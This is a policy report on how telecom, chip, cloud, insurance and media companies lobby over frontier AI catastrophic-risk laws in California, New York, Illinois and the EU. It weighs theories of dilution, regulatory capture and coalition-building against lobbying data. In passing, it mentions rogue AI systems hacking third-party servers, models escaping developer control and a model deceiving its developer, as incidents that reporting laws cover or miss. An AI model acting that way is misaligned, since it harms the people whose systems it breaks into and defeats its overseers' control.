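# How incumbent industries outside AI labs shape the rules for frontier AI

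## The industries, the rules and the public record

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024 the European Union and three US states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk from these models, meaning the risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control. These developers lobby over such laws, and so do many other businesses. Telecom operators, chip makers, cloud providers, insurers, media companies and large corporate users of AI meet legislators, answer government consultations and send experts to the committees that write technical standards. People who follow AI policy disagree about whether this activity strengthens or weakens the rules on catastrophic risk.

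### Who counts as an incumbent

An incumbent here is an established company or trade body whose main business is not developing frontier models. A developer is a company that trains an AI model, and a deployer is one that uses someone else's model in its own products or operations. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction between "frontier companies" and the "enterprise companies" that adopt their tools. Most incumbents are deployers, but they usually have other ties to developers too.

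Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors used to train and run models. Cloud providers rent out those processors in their data centres and resell access to finished models. Telecom operators carry the traffic and sometimes build their own data centres, but in AI they are mainly customers, buying models for call centres and network management. Banks, retailers and manufacturers are customers too. Publishers, broadcasters and record companies own material that developers want for training, and they either license it or sue over its use. Insurers sell cover against losses that AI may cause, and are the only industry listed here whose main business is judging how likely a large loss is.

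Microsoft, Google and Amazon are hard to classify as either incumbents or AI labs. Each runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. Google also trains the Gemini models, Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which rents computing power from them. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to share information on risk and safety, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Treating the three simply as incumbents would misclassify a good deal of AI-lab lobbying, while leaving them out would exclude most of the cloud industry.

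This report attributes each position these companies take to the business it serves. If Google objected to making data centres identify their customers, that would count as a cloud provider's position, while its comments on how developers should test models before release would count as a developer's. Some positions serve both businesses, and nobody outside a company can split its company-wide lobbying budget between them, so both go in a mixed category.

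Ownership of AI developers may become a little easier to trace. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require large developers to file a statement with the state. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. For a publicly traded developer the threshold is 50 percent, so a cloud company's minority stake would no longer be listed once the lab went public.

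### The rules at stake

The rules that deal most directly with catastrophic risk are frontier duties, which are legal duties on developers of frontier models, such as publishing safety frameworks, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. California was the first US state to impose them, through SB 53, signed in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting developers to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach and in places use the same wording.

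All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties fall only on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates. A telecom operator, an insurer or a newspaper group would have no duties under them unless it trained such a model itself. The laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. New York does not count a fall in the value of shares towards the $1 billion.

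The main differences, most of which Latham & Watkins (2026) set out in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, concern timing and outside checks:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
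| Deadline where death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

As of December 2026, only the Californian law is in force. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. The final version lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026.

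The Illinois audit is new in US law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has a framework that meets the Act and whether it follows that framework, so a developer with a weak framework could in principle pass. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because most accountants lack expertise in AI safety and most safety researchers lack audit experience. That shortage is a business opportunity for some incumbents. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has already joined with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice.

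Incident reporting laws do not cover every serious incident. SB 53 did not cover the first break-ins by rogue AI, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. The New York and Illinois texts have a similar gap. Under them, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. They also cover a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They usually will not cover a model that breaks into a third party's server without hurting anyone.

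California is already revisiting its law. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside the labs, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November his office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). No federal law imposes comparable duties, though Congress could pass a law that overrides state laws.

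Two tiers of the EU's AI Act matter here. One, Chapter V, covers general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Their developers must assess and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and developers must show compliance either by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The scope of the reporting duty is uncertain. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives the example of OpenAI, which did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

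Chapter III puts duties on AI systems used in "high-risk" settings such as hiring and lending, whoever made the underlying model. The EU has postponed its start. Chapter III is a use rule, as are most American state laws on AI, which deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants in one office and drafts emails in another, where only the first use may call for independent evaluation. A bank or telecom operator bears the cost of applying use rules to its own operations, while frontier duties fall on its supplier.

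Incumbents also lobby over three bodies of law that touch catastrophic risk less directly.

Chip controls limit who may buy advanced processors. The US Commerce Department already restricts exports through its Export Administration Regulations, and in early 2026 Congress was considering bills that would go further. The Remote Access Security Act, for example, would extend the controls to foreign customers who rent American chips over the internet.

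Copyright law governs what developers may train on. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including those well below the frontier, to have a policy for respecting EU copyright. The think tank Third Way describes this duty in *What Are Frontier AI Models*.

Liability law decides who pays after harm. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, creates a class of state-approved auditors that developers may choose to hire. If someone sues, a court can consider the audit, but the audit does not settle the case. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), went much further as introduced in February. It would have freed a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

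### What the records contain

Four main kinds of record document what an incumbent did about these rules, but each has large gaps.

In the United States, organisations that employ lobbyists must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Nvidia (2026) reported $1.29 million in lobbying expenses for the first quarter of the year. It listed five issue areas (trade, energy, labour and competition, the computer industry, and defence) and the bodies its staff had contacted on each. It named bills only under trade, including the Remote Access Security Act. The report doesn't divide the spending by issue, and readers can't apportion it by staff because the same five lobbyists appear under all five headings. Filers don't have to state their positions, so the report doesn't show whether Nvidia supported or opposed a bill. Comparing companies' totals is also risky because the Act lets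 filers use the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of its own. Nvidia used the tax definition, which includes state-level work that the Act's definition omits. It also includes the share of trade-association dues that pays for lobbying. Any such dues are part of Nvidia's total but aren't shown separately, and the association may report the same money again.

The EU Transparency Register covers lobbying of the European Commission, Parliament and Council. Registrants list the laws they track and the staff involved, and they estimate their yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range. They don't break those costs down by law. The Commission separately publishes lists of senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. The register is a poor guide to lobbying in national capitals, where governments settle the positions they take in the Council. Britain's narrower statutory register covers consultant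 lobbyists but not a company's own staff. India has no general lobbying register.

Consultation dockets are a better record of positions. A US agency that proposes a rule must normally publish it, invite written comments and consider them before making the rule final. Agencies also ask for comments on policy questions before any rule exists. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short notes, mass mailings and unusable files. A comment usually states what the commenter wants and why. It does not reveal what a company asked for in a private meeting, and a trade association's comment seldom shows which members pushed for it. A more basic limit is that this procedure binds federal agencies, whereas state legislatures wrote SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Evidence of positions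 on those laws is in successive drafts, hearings, letters and the lists of supporters and opponents that some legislative committees print.

Public rosters of standards committees list members' names and employers, but not who spoke, who drafted the text or who made concessions. That information would be in minutes and drafts, which standards bodies often share only with members. The listed employer can also mislead, since a consultant may attend on behalf of a client.

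### Agreement and influence

Even with a complete record, it would be hard to tell whether an industry caused a rule to change. If an industry asks for a weaker rule and gets one, its request may have caused the change, but officials may have wanted the weaker rule anyway, or other groups may have asked for it with more effect. Regulatory capture means that rules serve an organised interest at the public's expense because of that interest's own efforts, so establishing capture requires evidence that those efforts shaped the rules. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the point that a match between a rule and a group's preferences does not establish capture.

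The RAISE Act shows how hard it can be to attribute a change in the rules to a particular industry. The version Hochul signed required less of developers than the one the legislature had passed, and Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. They also brought the law close to California's, and Hochul praised it for creating a common benchmark between the two states. She might have wanted that for her own reasons, or she might equally have adopted an argument from companies that operate in many states, since they like uniform rules. The sequence of events fits both accounts. "The technology industry" also includes AI labs, so even firm proof of its influence would not by itself show that a chip maker or a telecom operator was involved.

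Winshell (2025) similarly reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53. Some claims about influence are even weaker. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests" when he signed SB 315, but in the remarks it printed he did not name a particular bill, draft or meeting.

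It is just as easy to overlook influence that an industry did have. If the first draft of a law was stricter, an industry that opposed the law may still have shaped it. Legislators may also weaken a bill in advance because they expect a fight, which leaves no lobbying record. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. An account that starts with SB 53 leaves out the requirements lost in that veto.

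Stronger evidence of influence would be a company's wording appearing in a later draft, an account from someone present at the discussions, or a change that only one industry had requested. Tran and colleagues report that large-scale comparisons of comments with final rules have found weak associations at best. Comments may seldom have much effect, or the requests that do may reach officials another way.

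## Four views of what incumbents do to catastrophic-risk rules

Few people have written about incumbents and catastrophic risk together, so the main arguments come from related subjects, such as the power of large technology companies, the economics of regulation, insurance markets and the strategy of AI safety campaigners. These arguments support four views. Incumbents may weaken rules on catastrophic risk. They may take over a strong regulator and use it against AI products that compete with them. They may help, by pushing duties onto developers and resisting deregulation. Or they may have little effect, because they want other things.

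### Incumbents weaken the rules

Incumbents could weaken catastrophic-risk rules in two ways. One is dilution, which is lobbying that weakens, narrows or delays a rule. The other is displacement, which happens when another AI issue takes attention or legislative time away from catastrophic risk. Dilution requires someone who wants a weaker rule, but displacement can happen even if the industry concerned has no opinion on catastrophic risk.

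Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, makes a detailed case for dilution in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Its argument starts with how the EU's AI Act leaves much of its detail to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that private bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies used to deal with matters like machine safety and the chemicals in toys, and the AI Act is the first law to use their standards for fundamental rights, transparency and fairness.

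Companies can pay staff to sit on the committees, and a multinational can do so in several countries at once. Some consultants who appeared to be independent turned out to work for the same large firms. Civil-society groups hold few seats. The group concludes that the largest technology companies are in effect writing the standards they will have to follow, and that they favour light requirements that are hard to enforce. If so, companies could end up having to do less even if the text of the Act stayed strict.

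This argument is about Big Tech and fundamental rights, so applying it to incumbents and catastrophic risk takes some extrapolation. The companies named include Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have mixed interests, but also Intel, Oracle, Qualcomm and Huawei, which are closer to ordinary incumbents. Corporate Europe Observatory also blames two European developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, for helping to undermine the Act, so AI companies themselves were responsible for some of the dilution it describes.

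AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that government and philanthropic interest in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, tied governments more closely to the technology industry, because most of the resulting safety efforts were voluntary and led by companies. One of its examples is Scale AI, a supplier of data and testing services that worked on standards with the British and American AI Safety Institutes. A company that sells tests may want more testing, so its involvement alone is weak evidence that the standards were diluted.

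The closest argument for displacement is in Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, although it is about popular campaigns and says little about industries. Leicht thinks most public support for AI regulation has little to do with loss of control or misuse, so a mass movement for AI safety would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. It would also have to keep changing its demands as the technology changed. He writes that a campaign built around a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations would be unworkable by now (the EU still uses that figure). Campaigners would also struggle to show progress, because nobody can see a fall in extinction risk, whereas road-safety campaigners can count deaths. Causes that are easier to explain would gradually take over, and politicians could satisfy the demand for AI regulation with laws that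 do little about catastrophe.

That last step also applies to incumbents, because a legislator who wants to be seen acting on AI can do it through a copyright bill. But Leicht himself recommends narrow groups with a single cause, such as artists campaigning on copyright, and fears a broad coalition that loses its purpose. Blaming publishers or record companies for displacing frontier rules also requires assuming that legislatures have room for only so much AI law. There is some sign of this in Britain. Hersey (2025) reported in *No UK AI bill timeline until copyright discussion complete, minister says* that the government thought it "premature" to discuss a timetable for a general AI bill before it had finished consulting on copyright.

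### Incumbents would take over a strong regulator

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects incumbents to do harm by asking for more regulation. He made the argument in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. The essay assumes that over ten or twenty years AI will clash with the economic interests of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to political pressure, including from those groups.

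Ball then imagines an agency whose only job is to prevent catastrophes from frontier models. If catastrophes begin, he expects the FBI and other agencies to take on much of the work. If none do, the new agency's staff have little to do except file safety certificates, and they will want to prove their value. Some parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or choose private schools that use it to cut costs, so public schools lose pupils and lay off staff. Teachers' unions complain to legislators, who turn to the agency because it oversees the general-purpose models that are probably being used for the teaching.

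In Ball's scenario, the agency has no power over education, but it holds certificates in which developers have given reasonable assurance that their models are safe. "Reasonable assurance" is vague enough for the agency to reopen the question. It writes a stern letter, then demands internal records, then perhaps sues, and grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers. The draft of SB 1047 that Ball read would also have let the agency change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, which are existing models adapted by further training. He thought the agency could use that power to reach products made for schools or law firms. Schools are only his example, and he invites readers to substitute any entrenched group.

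Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, extends the list to health care, finance and media companies. Ball argues that a central regulator would give all of them one place to lobby for slower development or narrower use of AI. They might ask that a licensed human review any AI output that competes with licensed work, and he cites a Nevada bill as an example. He accepts that these groups have every right to defend their interests, but objects that a technical agency would end up settling disputes between them and consumers, which he thinks elected legislatures should settle in the open.

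### The economics behind Ball's argument

Ball draws on public choice economics, which treats regulators, lobbyists and politicians as people with their own interests. Its most famous claim about regulation comes from Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit.

Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, action on substitutes and complements, and price-fixing. A subsidy is often less attractive than it looks because it draws in newcomers who then share it. Action on substitutes matters most for Ball's argument because it involves one industry using the state against another. In Stigler's example, butter producers want to suppress margarine.

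Stigler's main example was railways and trucks. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks. He expected the limits to be looser where farms had many trucks, where roads were good and where the average rail journey was long, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances. The limits followed that pattern, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation among states in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The railways' role was plainer in Texas and Louisiana, where trucks serving two or more railway stations, and so competing with the railway, were limited to 7,000 pounds, while those serving only one could carry 14,000. The comparison among states is weaker evidence of influence, and Stigler acknowledged that he was measuring only how well the rules matched the interests of the groups involved.

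Stigler also had to explain why politicians would favour an industry over a much larger public. He took the answer from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Lobbying takes money and effort, and everyone in a group shares the gains whether or not they helped. Members of a small group may each have enough at stake to contribute anyway, but each of several million consumers loses too little to bother. Stigler concluded, in ProMarket's (2021) summary, that the more compact group of producers organises better.

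In 1983, Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, added an account of why such rules look public-spirited. *Bootleggers and Baptists* is named after two groups that support laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because they remove the legal competition for a day. Yandle thought that industry and labour wanted protection from technological change as well as from competitors, so his theory fits AI easily. In Ball's story, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists, and the teachers' unions are the bootleggers. The two groups need not conspire, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that such alliances need not be cynical.

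Later economists have softened the theory. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists Stigler's best-known sentence as an overclaim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes Sam Peltzman's more moderate version, in which a safety rule can do good overall and still favour large firms. Drug-testing rules are one example, because established companies can bear the cost of testing more easily than small innovators. A catastrophic-risk law could likewise be worth having even if some incumbents profited from it.

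The bigger problem for Ball is that the theory does not settle which group will win. According to Olson, small groups with much at stake have an advantage, and the few companies that train frontier models fit that description very well. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler and Olson to AI law and names Big Tech as the group likely to capture regulators. Ball replies that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that far more interest groups outside the industry could try to sway a regulator. Large groups are at a disadvantage in Olson's theory, but less so if they already have unions, professional bodies and trade associations, as many on Ball's list do.

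Ball would replace the single regulator with several private ones. Government would authorise and oversee them, and developers could opt in to having one check whether they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, developers would gain protection from tort claims over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The private regulators would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. California's SB 813 follows a similar model, but without the liability protection.

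Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a capable agency. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US chip export controls with outdated computer systems and too little money, even though both parties support the controls. He concedes that competing private bodies would only partly relieve the political pressures. They would also let a developer choose the most lenient body, and he says his plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom.

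A reader of Hyperdimensional raised a different objection, that refusing a small regulator now may produce a larger one later. After a scandal, politicians with no agency to turn to would write a new law in a panic, and the same interest groups would lobby over it.

Ball still supports some duties for frontier developers. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had opposed SB 1047 but supported its successor, SB 53, in part because OpenAI's o1 model had led him to expect rapid gains in capabilities soon. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) proposes that frontier law cover large developers, regardless of which models they train or how customers use them. A disclosure law like SB 53 gives incumbents little to take over, though the new New York office that can make rules under the RAISE Act gives them somewhat more.

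### Incumbents help the rules

A company that buys AI has a reason to want duties placed on the company that makes it, because the alternative is often rules on how AI is used, which Ball himself says can spread paperwork across the economy. He adds that some harms are easier to prevent at the source. If people use one model to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he argues, it makes little sense for the police to pursue each case while the developer has no duty to act. A bank or telecom operator could use the same reasoning to ask for testing and incident reports from its supplier. It would be most interested in preventing failures that hurt its own business, and less interested in preventing harm to strangers, such as a model's help with a biological weapon.

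Incumbents can also block deregulation. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a form of preemption (federal law overriding state law). The Senate removed it after broad opposition. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation in win* called the vote a victory for creative-industry groups, which had campaigned against the moratorium. A broad moratorium could also have blocked state frontier laws, so groups defending artists' rights helped preserve states' ability to pass laws such as SB 53. Supporters of preemption tried again later and lost. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits a coalition that included child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders.

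Allies of this sort need not share the same fears. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, written from a safety advocate's standpoint, criticizes Senator Marsha Blackburn for worrying about the wrong threats, such as child safety, but agrees with her reasons for opposing the moratorium. The same episode showed that such alliances are vulnerable to separate deals. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Senator Ted Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that made room for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a law against AI imitation of artists' voices that Nashville's country music industry had championed. Blackburn later backed out of the deal. Had she kept to it, the music industry might have kept its protection while the moratorium blocked frontier AI laws. Other incumbents, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association,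 supported the moratorium from the start (Gundani, 2025).

Some campaigners want to build coalitions like this. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that AI safety will never match the AI industry's money and political influence unless it allies with other constituencies. A poll cited in the same article put existential risk last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, so it may need to be paired with other issues to reach the political agenda. McCoy is thinking more of workers and parents than of record companies, but his point about power applies at least as well to an industry with lobbyists. An industry is also more likely to ask for something in return.

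The rules an incumbent industry asks for could be harmful. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* warns against joining artists in a campaign for tighter copyright law. Limits on training data might keep useful material from alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That loss could outweigh any benefit from slower AI progress.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the remaining argument, that insurers often regulate risky industries more effectively than statutes do. Few businesses can operate without liability cover, so they accept the conditions insurers attach to it, and those conditions in time become standard practice. Fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities routinely enact model codes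 written by private bodies like it. Car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design. Insurers can also change their terms faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

CSIS thinks insurers are not yet doing this for AI. Most are "regulating by withdrawal", excluding AI losses from ordinary policies because they cannot tell which models a customer runs or whether its safeguards exist. To fix this, CSIS proposes measures including an incident database, licensed verification organisations and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses.

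Its main concern is that American businesses will adopt AI too slowly, and most of the policies it discusses cover deployers, so any effect on frontier developers would be indirect. Its closest precedent, cyber insurance, is also a little weak. CSIS credits cyber insurers with deciding how companies handled security in practice, but also says their market never developed the verification needed to control risk as well as price it.

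### Incumbents are mostly beside the point

The view that incumbents hardly matter has no prominent defender, but it is one reading of the public filings. Frontier duties impose no compliance costs on most incumbents, and companies lobby over what affects their profits. Telecom operators ask for radio spectrum, publishers for royalties and chip makers for export licences, and all of them could win or lose without changing what a developer must do about catastrophic risk. On this reading, developers, safety advocates and legislators settle the frontier rules among themselves.

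Nvidia's lobbying report for early 2026 is consistent with this, since it names bills only under the heading of trade. The Chamber of Commerce's support for the moratorium also fits, as Gundani attributes it to a wish for national consistency. Stigler's theory fits too, because industries could want everything on his list of what they seek from the state without caring about catastrophes.

Silence in the filings is weak evidence, however, because a trade association may speak for members that stay quiet. An industry can also affect catastrophic risk without mentioning it. A business that backed the moratorium to get uniform rules still supported a measure that threatened state frontier laws, and an export licence helps decide who can train a frontier model. A narrower claim, that incumbents rarely address frontier duties directly, is more plausible.

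### Where the views part

The four views differ over questions that evidence can help answer. Their holders seldom make explicit predictions, so the predictions in the table are inferred from their arguments.

| | Incumbents weaken the rules | Incumbents take over the regulator | Incumbents help | Incumbents are beside the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much weight do they carry? | A lot, especially in technical committees and late drafts | More as AI threatens their business, and most where one agency has broad powers | Enough to tip a close fight when they join other groups | Little on frontier rules, whatever they spend |
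| Do their demands reach frontier duties? | Yes, as requests for weaker or later duties; displacement does not require it | Yes, as requests to turn safety powers on competing products | Yes, as requests to put duties on developers | Rarely |
| Does insurance change developers' conduct? | Little, because insurers exclude the risk or set easy conditions | No clear prediction; Ball relies on private certifiers | Yes, once insurers can check what they cover | Little, because insurers mainly protect themselves |
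| Do issues compete for attention? | Yes, if displacement is at work; dilution does not depend on it | Yes, inside the agency, as other complaints crowd out catastrophic risk | No, other issues bring in supporters | No, the issues proceed separately |

Evidence that incumbents have a lot of influence would count against the view that they are irrelevant, but deciding among the other three views requires knowing what they used that influence for. Ball's view is also hard to test now because he was writing about the next ten or twenty years, and about an agency more powerful than any that a US state has yet created for frontier AI. A lack of takeovers today is therefore only weak evidence against his view.

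The wording of a request is more informative. An industry that wants fewer companies to count as frontier developers is diluting the rules. One that wants a catastrophic-risk agency to inspect AI tutors behaves as Ball predicts, and one that wants to see its supplier's audit results acts as an ally. A single company may do several of these things. For example, a bank could write one letter asking for duties on developers and another supporting a federal law that would cancel those duties.

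Insurance changes a developer's conduct only if the developer or its customers need cover, the insurer can check the developer's practices, and the developer then does something it would not have done anyway. An exclusion does not change the developer's conduct if it can carry on uninsured. The proposals from Ball and CSIS may also conflict, because protection from lawsuits over misuse would remove some of the losses that give an insurer a reason to set conditions.

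There is some experimental evidence on whether issues compete for attention. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Accounts of existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. The displacement at issue here would run the other way, with copyright or jobs displacing catastrophe, and it could happen in a crowded legislative calendar even if voters worried about all of these issues. Legislators can sometimes avoid this by putting two issues in one bill. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) found bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that did so.

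## How much weight incumbents carry compared with AI labs

Incumbents spend far more on federal lobbying than OpenAI and Anthropic, and they make up most of the organisations that lobby on AI. Their lobbying budgets also cover tax, trade, radio spectrum and many other issues, so a large total is weak evidence of how hard a company lobbies on catastrophic-risk rules. Consultation submissions and public positions on bills are better evidence, but they cover fewer companies.

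### Federal lobbying budgets

OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, counted $5.08 billion of federal lobbying by 15,768 organisations in 2025, according to a newsletter in the archive of Political Emails (2026). Anthropic spent $3.1 million of this and OpenAI nearly $3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). Together, the two labs spent about 0.1 percent of the total.

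Neither lab spent nearly enough to be among the fifty biggest spenders in Legis1's *Lobbying Organizations*, a ranking based on the filings. The US Chamber of Commerce is first with $71.2 million, and the fiftieth organisation spent $10.8 million. The incumbents' figures below come from that ranking, except Nvidia's, which comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

| Industry | Federal lobbying in 2025, in millions of dollars |
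|---|---|
| Telecom and cable | CTIA 23.4; NCTA 18.7; Comcast 16.6; T-Mobile 16.6; Verizon 16.4; Charter 13.6; AT&T 12.9 |
| Cloud | Amazon 18.8; Google 17.0; Microsoft 12.9; Oracle 11.9 |
| Insurance | AHIP 19.6; UnitedHealth 14.8 |
| Media | National Association of Broadcasters 12.7 |
| Chips | Qualcomm 11.9; Nvidia 4.9 |
| AI labs | Anthropic 3.1; OpenAI just under 3.0 |

CTIA is the trade body for wireless companies, NCTA for cable companies and AHIP for health insurers.

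Some of the incumbents' totals are probably too high. A company with its own lobbyists includes outside firms' fees in its reported spending, and those firms report the same fees as income, so adding the two counts that money twice. Legis1 warns that published tallies differ for reasons like this. But double counting can at most double a figure, and half of AT&T's total would still be twice what Anthropic spent.

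The insurers that might cover an AI developer's losses are mostly property and casualty companies, not health insurers, which have little to do with frontier AI. The property and casualty companies' trade body, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, spent $6.39 million on lobbying over twelve months, according to Legis1 (2026). That is about twice Anthropic's 2025 total, though Legis1 connects the spending to the cost of climate damage as well as to new regulation. The Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.9 million lobbying on copyright, AI and trade in the second quarter of 2025 alone, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025).

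The labs are catching up with some of these companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying, more than Nvidia's $1.25 million and almost as much as Oracle. OpenAI spent $1.2 million, slightly less than Nvidia, despite the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The larger cloud companies still spent much more: Amazon $4.36 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million. Meta, which is hard to classify because it trains large models of its own, spent more than any of them. It was still the biggest spender in Big Tech in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

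Lobbying spending continued to grow in the third quarter, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23 percent more than in the second, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. POGO counts more spending per company than the figures above do, so its growth rate is more useful here than its totals.

Nvidia is itself new to lobbying, having spent only $640,000 on it in 2024. The gap between incumbents and labs is therefore largely between companies that have lobbied Washington for decades and companies that started recently.

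### What the budgets leave out

Anthropic's lobbyists reported working on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's lobbyists listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. A telecom operator with eight times Anthropic's lobbying budget could easily spend less than Anthropic on safety standards without its filings showing it.

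Spending totals also don't show which side a company is on. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that companies disagree and some want more oversight. The totals also mainly cover spending in Washington, while duties for frontier AI became law in California, New York and Illinois.

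Counting campaign donations would narrow the gap considerably. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political action committee that supports President Trump. That is more than eight times OpenAI's lobbying budget for 2025. The couple are also among the biggest funders of Leading the Future, a committee that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. This is personal money, so it shouldn't be counted in the company's total, but legislators may not make that distinction.

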